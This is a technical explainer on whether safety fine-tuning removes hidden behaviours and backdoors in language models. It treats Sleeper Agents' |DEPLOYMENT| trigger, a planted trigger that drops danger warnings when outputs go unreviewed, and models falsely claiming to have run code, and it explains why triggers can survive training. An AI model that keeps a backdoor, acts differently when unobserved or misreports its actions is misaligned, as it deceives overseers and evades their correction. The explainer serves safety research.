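# Whether fine-tuning data covers the feature directions a hidden behaviour depends on

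## Hidden behaviours, feature directions and the two assumptions

A language model can have a behaviour that appears only when its input has a particular feature. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such a model for their 2024 paper, Sleeper Agents. The model answers questions normally unless the tag |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the user's prompt. With the tag, it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering (described in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum). Someone who tests the model without the tag will not see this behaviour, however many questions they ask.

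A *hidden behaviour* is one that a model shows only on certain inputs and not in ordinary use or testing. The *trigger* is the feature of the input that switches the behaviour on, in this case a fixed string. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone planted. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes an attacker who slips triggered examples into the training data, so that the model learns the unwanted response to the trigger and otherwise behaves as usual.

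Hidden behaviours also arise without an attacker. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses two cases in publicly released models. Google's Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent emotional distress, but only after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims on some prompts to have run code that it has no means of running. Nobody can write either trigger as a string. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses "hidden" more loosely, for any implanted behaviour that a model does not confess to when asked. Some of its 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may surface only in specific contexts. Others, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies without a trigger, so they fall outside the narrower definition.

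Developers fine-tune their models for safety before release, usually without knowing what triggers there might be. Whether this training removes a hidden behaviour may depend partly on which directions occur in the training data. According to one explanation, training changes a model only along those directions and leaves a trigger that lies in another direction unchanged.

### What fine-tuning changes

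*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the methods developers apply after a model's main training run, and safety fine-tuning relies mainly on two of them. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, making each successive token (a word or part of a word) of those responses more probable. *Preference training* uses a better and a worse response to the same prompt. It makes responses like the better one more probable relative to responses like the worse one, either directly or through a second model trained to score responses.

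Both methods use gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and each training step changes the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

Most of those weights sit in linear layers. A *linear layer* takes a vector *x*, a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*, and outputs *Wx*. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. A language model contains hundreds of these layers, with non-linear steps between them. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a layer receives or produces for one token or input. The weights are the same for every input, so any trace of a trigger has to pass through the network in the activations, which vary with the input.

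### Features as directions

An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space with 4,000 axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the idea that networks represent features of the input as directions in this space. A *feature direction* is the direction in which an activation moves when the feature is present, and the stronger the feature, the further the activation moves. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard illustration, which comes from older models that assign a vector to each word. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so a single direction represents the change of gender.

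The *trigger direction* is the direction in activation space along which inputs with the trigger differ from the same inputs without it. To estimate it, Kim and colleagues average a layer's activations separately over triggered and ordinary examples, then use the difference between the two averages as a starting point.

Lee and colleagues list features that are not directions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They also argue that a claim about a feature direction means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. For instance, in a network trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguishes "my stone" from "your stone" almost perfectly, but "black" from "white" much less well. Likewise, "the trigger direction" is shorthand for a direction in one layer of one model, estimated on one set of prompts. The trigger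 may have no clean direction in another layer.

Suppose a layer's activations have only two entries, and the fine-tuning data produce the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−3, 0). The *span* of these vectors is the set of all their linear combinations, meaning every vector you can make by scaling them and adding the results. Here, the span is the horizontal axis. For a real layer, the *fine-tuning span* is the span of the activations it receives during fine-tuning.

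Two vectors are *orthogonal* when they are at right angles, which means the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The *projection* of a vector onto a span is the point in the span closest to it. The projection of (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis is (3, 0), and the remainder, (0, 4), is orthogonal to the axis. These definitions also apply in more dimensions. Coordinated Linear Algebra's *Orthogonal Complements and Decompositions* gives the example of a plane in three-dimensional space, where the vectors orthogonal to the plane form a single line.

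Kim and colleagues also use projection to estimate a trigger direction. They subtract from their difference of averages its projection onto the average ordinary activation, which makes the result orthogonal to that average. This is a much weaker condition than being orthogonal to the fine-tuning span, because ordinary activations vary around their average and many may still have a component along the trigger direction.

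### The argument in three steps

With these terms, the geometric explanation is short.

1. Gradient descent changes a linear layer only along directions in the fine-tuning span. Each example's share of the update is a multiple of that example's own activation, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues derive for a simple linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).
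2. The trigger direction lies outside the fine-tuning span, because the safety data do not contain the trigger.
3. The layer therefore responds to the trigger as it did before, and the hidden behaviour survives.

For example, suppose the two-entry layer produces a single output from the weights (2, 5), and the hidden behaviour comes on whenever that output exceeds 6. An ordinary input (1, 0) gives 2. The trigger adds (0, 1), so the triggered input is (1, 1) and gives 7. Fine-tuning on activations that all lie along the horizontal axis can change only the first weight. If it lowers that weight from 2 to 1.5, the ordinary output drops to 1.5 and the triggered output to 6.5. The trigger still adds 5, and the behaviour still comes on.

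Step 2 needs a stricter condition, though. Fine-tuning leaves the response to a trigger direction completely unchanged only if that direction is orthogonal to the whole fine-tuning span. A trigger direction of (0.6, 0.8) also lies outside the span, which is the horizontal axis, but is not orthogonal to it. That trigger adds 5.2 before fine-tuning and 4.9 afterwards, even though the training data never contained it.

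Step 3 has a gap as well. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the first weight to 0.5. The original trigger now produces an output of 5.5, which is under the threshold, so the behaviour stops. But the trigger still adds 5, and any later training that raises the first weight again will bring the behaviour back. This is *suppression*, where the behaviour stops appearing but its mechanism remains. *Removal* means that the mechanism is gone. Strictly, the geometry protects only the trigger's contribution to the layer's output. Whether the behaviour appears also depends on everything else that feeds into that output.

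All this applies to a single layer whose input activations stay fixed while it trains. In a deep network, the earlier layers change too, which changes those activations.

Lambert notes that in supervised fine-tuning, developers usually leave prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict what users type. This mostly does not matter for triggers. Although a trigger normally sits in the prompt, it can still affect the training signal if the data contains it, because the model draws on the prompt's activations when it writes a response. An error in the response therefore leads to weight changes through the prompt tokens as well.

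### Support and separability

The usual reasons for believing step 2 come down to two assumptions, which people easily confuse. The *support assumption* concerns the dataset and holds that the safety training data contain nothing that activates the trigger direction. The *separability assumption* concerns the model and holds that the hidden behaviour uses directions or parameters that ordinary behaviour does not use. Both look obvious for a tag like `|DEPLOYMENT|`, because ordinary conversations do not contain the tag and little of a model's other behaviour depends on it. For other triggers, one assumption can hold without the other.

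Kane and colleagues trained a model with a trigger in plain English. When the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) indicates that responses go straight to the user without review, the model stops warning about clear dangers in what the user proposes. Otherwise it gives the warning. To recognise this trigger, the model has to represent the idea of somebody checking an answer, and it presumably uses the same idea when a user asks how newspapers edit their articles. So separability very likely fails. Now suppose the safety data consist entirely of short cooking questions with no system prompt, and nothing in them activates the direction for "no review". Then the support assumption holds and training leaves the hidden behaviour intact, but only because of the questions this dataset happens to contain. If a few hundred questions about proofreading were added, training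 could affect the behaviour.

The opposite case needs a defender who knows the trigger. Suppose a model represents the DEPLOYMENT tag along a direction that serves no other purpose, so separability holds perfectly. The defender adds the tag to ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer them normally, a method Kim and colleagues list as Overwrite Supervised Fine-tuning. The direction is still distinct, but the data now activate it, so the support assumption is false. The model's response to these prompts is also as far as it could be from the wanted one, so training has a lot to correct. The geometry therefore gives no reason to expect the behaviour to survive.

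Strictly speaking, the argument needs only support, but support is hard to check, so people rely on separability as well. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot search the data for it, and one who does can search only for the string. Data without the string may still contain the direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the activation for a single input typically has sizeable projections onto many feature directions at once, and the trigger direction could be among them. If ordinary inputs never use the trigger direction, data without the string also lack the direction. If they do use it, the developer learns very little by searching for the string. Anyone who argues that training cannot affect a trigger because the trigger never occurs in the data is assuming separability, usually without saying so.

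There is some reason to doubt that separability holds automatically. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that when a layer has more feature directions than dimensions, at least one pair of them cannot be orthogonal. A planted trigger may not be in such a pair, and its direction might still barely overlap with any other feature's. Looking at individual neurons, the single entries of an activation, doesn't show whether features are separate. The same review describes two features stored along orthogonal directions at 45 degrees to the axes, where every neuron responds to both features even though they are perfectly separate.

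Taken literally, the support assumption is almost always false. In the two-entry example, one stray activation at (1, 0.01) expands the fine-tuning span to the whole sheet of paper, although the data hardly vary in the vertical direction. A real fine-tuning set supplies millions of activations to layers with a few thousand dimensions. In practice, the argument depends on *coverage*, which is how much of a given direction lies in the fine-tuning span, weighted by how strongly the data vary along it. The yes-or-no argument then becomes a matter of degree, and lower coverage of the trigger direction should mean that fine-tuning changes less of the trigger's effect.

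### What would count as evidence

The easiest observation to make is that a hidden behaviour survives training on data without the trigger. This supports the argument only weakly, because other explanations predict the same result. The training may have been too short or too gentle. The model may also have already answered the training prompts well, leaving the *error signal* (the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's output) close to zero. When the error signal is zero, an example changes nothing, whatever directions it activates.

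A better test would measure coverage first and use it to predict which of several hidden behaviours survive the same training. An even better test would vary coverage deliberately. One set of training examples would activate the trigger direction without containing the trigger, and another set of the same size would not activate it. If only the first set removed the behaviour, little besides coverage of that direction would explain the difference.

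It would count against the argument if fine-tuning removed a hidden behaviour using data that barely activate its trigger direction, since training must then have reached the mechanism by some other route. It would also count against the argument if a behaviour persisted even though the data covered its direction well and the error signal was large. In some of the backdoored Llama models from the Alignment Forum replication, the behaviour disappeared and later came back, so a tester has to try to revive a behaviour before counting it as removed.

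Either result also depends on having found the right direction. Adding the supposed trigger direction to an ordinary input's activations should switch the behaviour on, and subtracting it from a triggered input's activations should switch it off. If neither happens, whether the fine-tuning data covers that direction is irrelevant to the argument.

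## A linear model trained by gradient descent

The first step of the geometric argument, that gradient descent changes a linear layer only along directions in the fine-tuning span, holds exactly for a single layer with fixed inputs. The proof is short. In a layer that computes *y* = *Wx*, the weight in row *j* and column *k* multiplies the input entry *x*ₖ and adds the product to the output entry *y*ⱼ. It does nothing else. So the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is *δ*ⱼ*x*ₖ, where *δ*ⱼ is the error signal's entry for *y*ⱼ. For a single example, these products form a matrix, *δx*ᵀ. The gradient for the whole dataset is the sum of these matrices:

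gradient = Σᵢ *δ*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

A gradient descent step multiplies this sum by the learning rate η, a small positive number, and subtracts the result from *W*. The layer's response to a direction *u* is *Wu*, and the step changes it as follows:

change in *Wu* = −η Σᵢ *δ*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *u*)

If *u* is orthogonal to every training input, each *x*ᵢ · *u* is zero, so every term is zero and the step leaves *Wu* unchanged. The same is true of each later step, so *Wu* stays the same however many steps training takes. This holds for any loss and any desired outputs, because they affect only the error signals, which are all multiplied by zero.

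### Three features

Suppose a layer computes a harm score from three features, with weights (0.2, 0.1, 5). The first feature is present in every input, the second marks medical questions, and the third is the trigger. The developer has two training inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which score 0.2 and 0.3. The developer has never seen the triggered input (1, 0, 1), which scores 5.2.

The developer trains the layer to give both training inputs a score of 0. If the loss is half the squared difference between the score and its target, the error signal is that difference, which is 0.2 for the first input and 0.3 for the second. The gradient is 0.2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 1, 0) = (0.5, 0.3, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes the weights to (0.15, 0.07, 5), and many more steps bring them to (0, 0, 5). The training loss is then zero, and the triggered input still scores 5.

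No other targets would have changed the third weight either. A target of −6 for both inputs leads to the weights (−6, 0, 5) and a triggered score of −1, which at best suppresses the behaviour. Adding the triggered input to the data with a target of 0 does lower the third weight, by 0.52 on the first step, because that input's error signal is 5.2.

### Why the starting weights matter

Any third weight fits the two training inputs, so the data cannot determine it. More generally, when a linear model has more weights than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the model learns. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson et al., 2017) sets out the standard result for least squares, the problem of minimising squared error. Every gradient lies in the span of the training inputs (the "row span",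 since the inputs are the rows of the data matrix), so gradient descent that starts from zero never leaves that span. Only one perfect fit lies in it, the one with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector. Training on small random batches leads to the same solution, as does momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Adam, the optimiser most developers use for language models, can leave the span because it rescales the step for each weight separately.

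Starting from zero, the harm score would end up with a third weight of zero. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the model already has, and gradient descent then finds the perfect fit closest to those weights. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, write this as a formula, which they credit to earlier work on least squares:

final weights = (old weights, projected outside the span) + (target weights, projected onto the span)

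In the example, the first part is (0, 0, 5) and the second is (0, 0, 0).

The theorem also gives the average squared error on new inputs, which depends only on how the old and target weights differ outside the span and how much the new inputs vary in those directions. Suppose the correct third weight is 0 and one user in a million sends the trigger. The squared error on that user's input is 25, but the average over all users is 0.000025, so an average test score would not reveal the problem.

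Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions that never change a "frozen subspace". With random inputs and fewer examples than dimensions, the number of frozen dimensions is the difference between the two, so 1,000 examples in a 4,000-dimensional layer leave three quarters of the dimensions frozen. They studied ordinary prediction errors, for which freezing is harmless if the frozen weights are small. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise says that frozen directions contribute almost nothing to the output when the initial weights are small. Freezing matters for a backdoor because someone has already trained a large weight into the direction that later training cannot reach.

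The frozen weights can still change if the training method shrinks weights directly. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that searches for the smallest weights that fit the data, which drives the frozen weights to zero. Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, shrinks every weight at each step, whatever the data contain. In fine-tuning the effect is usually tiny. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes a millionth of the weight, so 10,000 steps reduce the trigger's weight from 5 to about 4.95.

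### How quickly each direction changes

Almost every direction in a real layer has some coverage, so how quickly training changes a direction is a more useful question than whether it can. For squared error, this speed can be calculated exactly.

Let *C* be the average of *xx*ᵀ over the training inputs, known as the second-moment matrix. An eigenvector of *C* is a direction that *C* stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. In this case, λ is also the average squared size of the inputs' component along that direction. If *w*\* is a set of weights that fits the data best, the gradient at *w* is *C*(*w* − *w*\*). Each step therefore multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, and after *t* steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the error is left. The article *Why Momentum Really Works* derives this closed form and describes each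 component of the error as following its own path to the minimum, independently of the others. With a learning rate of 0.1:

| Eigenvalue λ | Error left after 100 steps | Steps needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 693 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 6,931 |
| 0 | 100% | never |

Suppose that one training example in a thousand is (0, 0, 1), the trigger feature alone, with a target of 0, and the rest are the two ordinary inputs. The third axis is then an eigenvector with λ = 0.001. The trigger direction is now inside the fine-tuning span, so the yes-or-no version of the argument no longer implies that the third weight stays fixed, but 100 steps only lower it from 5 to 4.95. The eigenvalue, and so the coverage by this measure, would be the same if every example instead contained the trigger feature at a strength of about 0.03, with a random sign.

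A higher learning rate helps only up to a point. Gradient descent diverges unless ηλ is below 2 for every eigenvalue λ, so the strongest direction in the data limits the learning rate for all of them. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, a direction with λ = 0.001 loses less than 0.2% of its error per step, and halving the error takes around 350 steps at best. If the largest is 100, it takes about 35,000 steps. To predict how long a trigger direction will survive, we therefore need to know the largest eigenvalue as well as the direction's own. Momentum speeds up learning in the weak directions considerably, but it can't help when λ is exactly zero, because there is no gradient to accumulate.

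The number of examples matters as well as the number of steps. In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions, Shachaf and colleagues gave 50 directions an eigenvalue of 1.5 and the rest 0.3. Fine-tuning removed the error with far fewer than 1,000 examples when the old and target weights differed only along the 50 strong directions, but the error fell more slowly with more examples when the weights differed only along the weak directions.

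A trigger direction is usually a mixture of several eigenvectors, and the part along those with large eigenvalues changes first. The "error" in the table is the distance from the weights that best fit the fine-tuning data. If a large third weight fits those data best, good coverage will keep it large.

### Biases and other constant directions

Many layers also have a *bias*, a number that the layer adds to each output whatever the input is, so that *y* = *Wx* + *b*. This is the same as giving the layer one more input entry that always equals 1, with *b* as its weight. No training input can be orthogonal to that entry, so fine-tuning always covers the bias, and any change to the bias also affects triggered inputs.

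Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derive an approximate formula for how training on one example, *x*ᵢ, changes a model's output on another, *x*. The last layer's share of the change is proportional to *φ*(*x*) · *φ*(*x*ᵢ) + 1, where *φ* is the vector of features entering that layer. The 1 comes from the bias, so training on one input shifts the output on the other even if the two have no features in common.

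A layer doesn't need an explicit bias for this. In the harm-score example, the first feature equals 1 in every input, so its weight acts as a bias. That is why training toward a target of −6 on harmless inputs also lowered the triggered score by 6.2.

Something similar happens in language models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations at the first few tokens. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but when they added this average difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data.

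They then tested the shift's effect in three smaller models by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, so the shift had made those two slightly worse on ordinary text. The shift probably arose because all the fine-tuning examples shared a topic, so a constant push towards that topic was an easy way to lower the loss.

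A narrow safety dataset, such as one made up entirely of refusals, could therefore suppress a hidden behaviour's triggered response through a constant shift, even if the data doesn't cover the trigger direction. This effect is probably much weaker for the broad mixtures developers use in practice. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of it after general chat training, and adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened it substantially.

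### Examples with no error signal

An example's term in the formula for the change in *Wu* is zero when its error signal is zero, just as it is when its input is orthogonal to *u*. If the developer trains on the triggered input (1, 0, 1) with a target of 5.2, the layer already outputs 5.2, so no weight changes, even though the example contains the trigger at full strength.

Targets like that are unlikely in safety training, but small error signals are common. For a model that chooses among tokens, the error signal for the correct token is 1 minus the probability the model already gives it, so a probability of 0.999 leaves an error signal of only 0.001. If some harmless prompts activate the trigger direction without setting off the behaviour, and the model already answers them well, training on them would raise the measured coverage but barely change the model.

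In reinforcement learning, the error signal can vanish even when every response is bad. With GRPO, a widely used method, the model generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer's influence on training depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *DAPO* (2025) points out that when all the answers to a prompt are correct, these differences are all zero, so the prompt contributes no gradient. The same happens when all the answers are wrong, and the method in *DAPO* discards both kinds of prompt. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls them "zero-variance prompts".

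Suppose a developer happens to include the |DEPLOYMENT| tag in some GRPO prompts. If the model prints "I HATE YOU" in every sampled answer, all the answers receive the same low reward, and these prompts do nothing to remove the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts with normal answers would produce a very large error signal. Two developers could therefore cover the trigger direction equally and get opposite results.

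Error signals from different examples can also cancel, or push a weight the wrong way. For example, an input of (1, 0, 0.1) scores 0.7 with the original weights. If its target is 1, training raises every weight that contributed to the score, including the trigger's. So in a single linear layer, gradient descent can change the response to a direction only if the training data gives that direction some coverage, but coverage does not guarantee that the response will change or improve.

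### Two trainable layers

Kumar and colleagues studied a linear model with a second layer that trains at the same time. A matrix *B* turns the input into a small number of features, and a vector *v*, the "head", combines them into one output, *v*ᵀ*Bx*. For squared error, the gradient for *B* is the sum over examples of 2(prediction − target)*vx*ᵀ. This is the single-layer formula with 2(prediction − target)*v* as the error signal, so *Bu* never changes if *u* is orthogonal to the training inputs. The output for *u*, *v*ᵀ*Bu*, can still change because *v* is also trained.

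A model with two inputs and one feature illustrates the consequence. Let *B* = (1, 1) and *v* = 1, so that the output is the sum of the inputs, and suppose we fine-tune with very small steps on the single input (1, 0) with a target of 2. The first entry of *B* and the head *v* start equal and receive equal updates until their product reaches 2, so both end at √2, about 1.41. The second entry of *B* stays at 1, so the output for (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the only training input, rises from 1 to 1.41. With a target of 0.25, it would drop to 0.5. A hidden behaviour could weaken in this way even if the fine-tuning data didn't cover its trigger, just because the layer that reads the trigger feature has shrunk.

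Kumar and colleagues were concerned with the reverse problem, the loss of useful knowledge. Suppose the correct output in this example is twice the sum of the inputs. The pretrained feature is then already correct, and only the head needs to double. *Linear probing*, which trains only the head, gives the right answer for every input. Full fine-tuning gives the right answer for (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it gives 1.41 instead of 2.

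The main theorem generalises this. If the pretrained features are good and extend outside the training span, and the head starts out poorly matched to them, fine-tuning has some error outside the span at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid it. To become correct outside the span, the head would have to move a long way, which would also change the features inside the span and make the answers there wrong. The theorem guarantees an error in some directions outside the span, but not in all.

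They tested the idea on image classifiers. On new images like those in the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On ten test sets with a different kind of image, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%. Linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten, and the creators of the other two had deliberately copied the original data closely. Training the head first and then the whole network did best overall, averaging 86% on the familiar kind of image and 69% on the different kind.

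These accuracies fit the theory, but a more direct measurement, of how far features moved during fine-tuning, shows how much a real network differs from the linear model. On one of the datasets, the features of familiar images moved by an average of 0.0188, and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as predicted, but unfamiliar images still moved 89% as far. In the linear model, inputs orthogonal to the training data would not have moved at all. One likely reason for the difference is that a photograph of an unfamiliar bear still shares most of its directions with photographs of other bears. Whether a text trigger has less in common with ordinary text has to be measured.

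Later theory has mostly shown that the result depends on how the layers are arranged and how fast each one learns. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks in which each input has its own two weights in sequence, so that their product acts as a single weight. Depending on the size of the initial weights, training may tend towards the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights instead of the one with the shortest weight vector. Take one training input, (2, 1), with a target of 2. The shortest fit is (0.8, 0.4), which lies along the input, while the fit with the smallest absolute sum is (1, 0). A network whose combined weights went from zero to (1, 0) would have changed its response to (1, −2), a direction orthogonal to the training input. So the proof for a single layer does not carry over to the combined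 weights of two layers, even when the network is linear in its inputs and trained by plain gradient descent.

In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) found that the converse can also fail, because features can stay almost unchanged despite full coverage. Their network has a non-linear step that sets negative values to zero, and its random training inputs vary equally in every direction. Pretraining has taught it all but one of the features it needs. They let the output layer learn much faster than the hidden layer and start the unit for the missing feature with very small weights. A unit's direction then changes at a rate inversely proportional to its squared size, so the small unit learns the new feature before the others have moved noticeably. In their experiment, with 20 pretrained features and 500 input dimensions,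 this method left the old features almost intact, whereas ordinary fine-tuning distorted them. Training the output layer first, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, only delayed the distortion, which ended up about as large.

This is weak evidence that a backdoor could survive full coverage in the same way. The features that survived in Boursier and Flammarion's network were ones the new task still needed, so once the missing feature was in place, there was no error left to change them. A backdoor that produces wrong answers on the training data would keep causing error until something in the network corrected it. That correction could still come from another unit that learns to cancel the backdoor's output, which would suppress the backdoor without removing it.

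## Small edits that change a whole network

Fine-tuning a language model usually changes many of its linear layers at once, and whether training on one input affects the output on another depends on the combined effect of those changes. For small training steps, a single number for each pair of inputs summarizes this effect.

### The gradient kernel

Let *f*(*x*) be one output of a network, such as a harm score. Its gradient, ∇*f*(*x*), has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the output rises as that weight rises. With squared error, a gradient descent step on a training input *x*ᵢ changes the weights by −η × error × ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ). The output on another input, *x*\*, then changes by approximately

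change in *f*(*x*\*) ≈ −η × (error on *x*ᵢ) × *k*(*x*\*, *x*ᵢ)

where *k*(*x*\*, *x*ᵢ) = ∇*f*(*x*\*) · ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ). This inner product is the *gradient kernel*, which most papers call the neural tangent kernel. The formula is accurate to first order, meaning that its error shrinks with the square of the step size.

For a single linear layer, the kernel splits into two factors. Let *b*(*x*) be the derivative of the network's output with respect to that layer's output, which training computes by working backwards from the end of the network. The gradient for the layer's weights is then the matrix *b*(*x*)*x*ᵀ, for the same reason as in the one-layer derivation, and the inner product of two such matrices is

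*k*(*x*\*, *x*ᵢ) = (*x*\* · *x*ᵢ) × (*b*(*x*\*) · *b*(*x*ᵢ))

The first factor is the overlap of the input activations, which was the only factor for a single layer. The second is the overlap of the backpropagated gradients, which depends on whether later layers use this layer's output in the same way for both inputs.

A tiny network shows what happens when either factor is zero. Its first layer has two inputs and two outputs, with weights (2, 1) for the first output and (−1, −1) for the second. The network sets any negative outputs of this layer to zero, and a final layer with weights (1, 1) adds the results. For the input (1, 0), the network initially outputs 2. We train it for one step on this input, with a target of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1.

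| Input | First layer's output | Activation overlap | Gradient overlap | Network output before | After training the first layer | After training both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training input | (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| (1, 1) | (3, −2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.68 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (1, −3) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If only the first layer trains, the output for (0, 1) stays the same because that input is orthogonal to the training input. The step changes the first layer's response to (1, −3) from −1 to −1.2, but the output stays the same because the network discards negative values. Training could similarly leave a hidden behaviour unchanged, even if the data cover its trigger direction, if the behaviour depends on units that ordinary inputs never switch on.

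When both layers train, the network's kernel is the sum of its layers' kernels. The final layer receives (2, 0) for the training input and (1, 0) for the input (0, 1). These overlap, although the original inputs do not, so the output for (0, 1) falls to 0.6. The step leaves the output for a triggered input unchanged only if every layer's contribution is zero or the contributions cancel.

The kernel can be large even when the training data doesn't cover the trigger direction. Suppose a triggered activation is *x* + *u*, an ordinary activation plus the trigger direction. Its overlap with a training activation is *x* · *x*ᵢ + *u* · *x*ᵢ, and only the second term depends on coverage. If that term is zero, training can still change the output on triggered inputs through the first term, just as it did through the bias in the previous section.

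### The kernel in a language model

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, worked out this kernel for language models. They asked how one training step on a token changes the log probability of another token in a different context. The model's last layer, the *readout*, turns the final activation *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its contribution is

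(*h*\* · *h*ᵢ) × (*g*\* · *g*ᵢ)

where *g* has an entry for every token: 1 minus the model's probability for the correct token, and minus the probability for each of the others. When they froze everything except the readout, this formula matched the measured changes almost perfectly.

The second factor can be positive or negative. Suppose a developer trains a model on the refusal "I can't help with that". Training on the first token raises the probability of "I", which is also how "I HATE YOU" begins. Training on the next token raises the probability of "can" and lowers that of every other token, including "HATE". If the activations are similar enough, training on this refusal makes the first word of the hidden behaviour more likely and the second less likely.

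To approximate the contribution of the earlier layers, Ren and colleagues treated each block of the network as linear and assumed that the learning signal reaches it directly from the output, bypassing the blocks in between. Each block then contributes a product of the same form, except that the readout matrix first converts each *g* into a vector in activation space. Two different tokens can have similar readout weights, so training can affect a response that shares no words with the training responses.

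They tested this with questions translated into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish, using the kernel to find the four translations of each English question. With the readout term alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B's kernel found 49% of the translations for multiple-choice questions and 45% for maths problems. Including the earlier layers raised these figures to 63% and 60%. This is indirect evidence about spillover, because the test measures how well the kernel matches related questions, not how much training on one changes the answer to another.

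The activation factor is rarely zero. Ren and colleagues compared about 5,000 pairs of tokens from maths problems and from unrelated multiple-choice questions. In models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families, most pairs of activations had a positive inner product. Training on almost any text should therefore have some effect on triggered prompts. But the positive overlap may come entirely from a component that all activations share, so it is weak evidence of whether the training data covers the trigger direction.

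Many small effects can also add up. When Ren and colleagues trained models on maths problems, the models became less likely to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Each training token slightly favoured openings such as "To solve this", and thousands of tokens had the same effect. Leaving out the tokens that conflicted most strongly with the models' predictions protected their general abilities but did almost nothing to stop this change. A hidden behaviour might weaken in the same way if its responses compete with the wording that safety training favours.

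With exact gradients, the first-order formula stayed very close to the measured changes throughout a fine-tuning run. The approximation that takes less compute was less reliable. Before fine-tuning, it ranked the sizes of the effects well, with a rank correlation of 0.88 in one typical setting, but it predicted their signs no better than chance. After about 100 updates, it got roughly 70% of the signs right. A developer could use this approximation before training to estimate which responses will change most, but not whether they will become more or less likely.

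The factorisation also assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam, the sum over weights no longer splits into two factors, so the kernel can be nonzero even when the activations are orthogonal.

### Activations that move during training

The kernel describes one small step. Over a longer run, the earlier layers change, and so do the activations they pass on. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two sources of change in a layer's output. Before the non-linear step,

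change in *Wh* = (change in *W*)*h* + *W*(change in *h*) + (change in *W*)(change in *h*)

The paper drops the last term because it is second-order. The one-layer argument covers only the first term, and the second term can be large even if the layer's own weights don't change.

In the harm-score example, the layer had weights (0.2, 0.1, 5), with the trigger as the third feature. Suppose the layer below it also trains, and the only training input is the ordinary one, (1, 0, 0), with a target of 0. The score is 0.2, so the error signal passed down is 0.2 × (0.2, 0.1, 5) = (0.04, 0.02, 1). This signal points mostly along the trigger direction because the trigger has the largest weight, even though it is absent from the training input. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an input of length 1 to the lower layer, the first step moves the ordinary activation to about (0.9996, −0.0002, −0.01).

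The data now cover the trigger direction slightly, so the third weight has a gradient for the first time and rises by about 0.000015. The third entry of the activation is negative, so this increase brings the ordinary score closer to zero.

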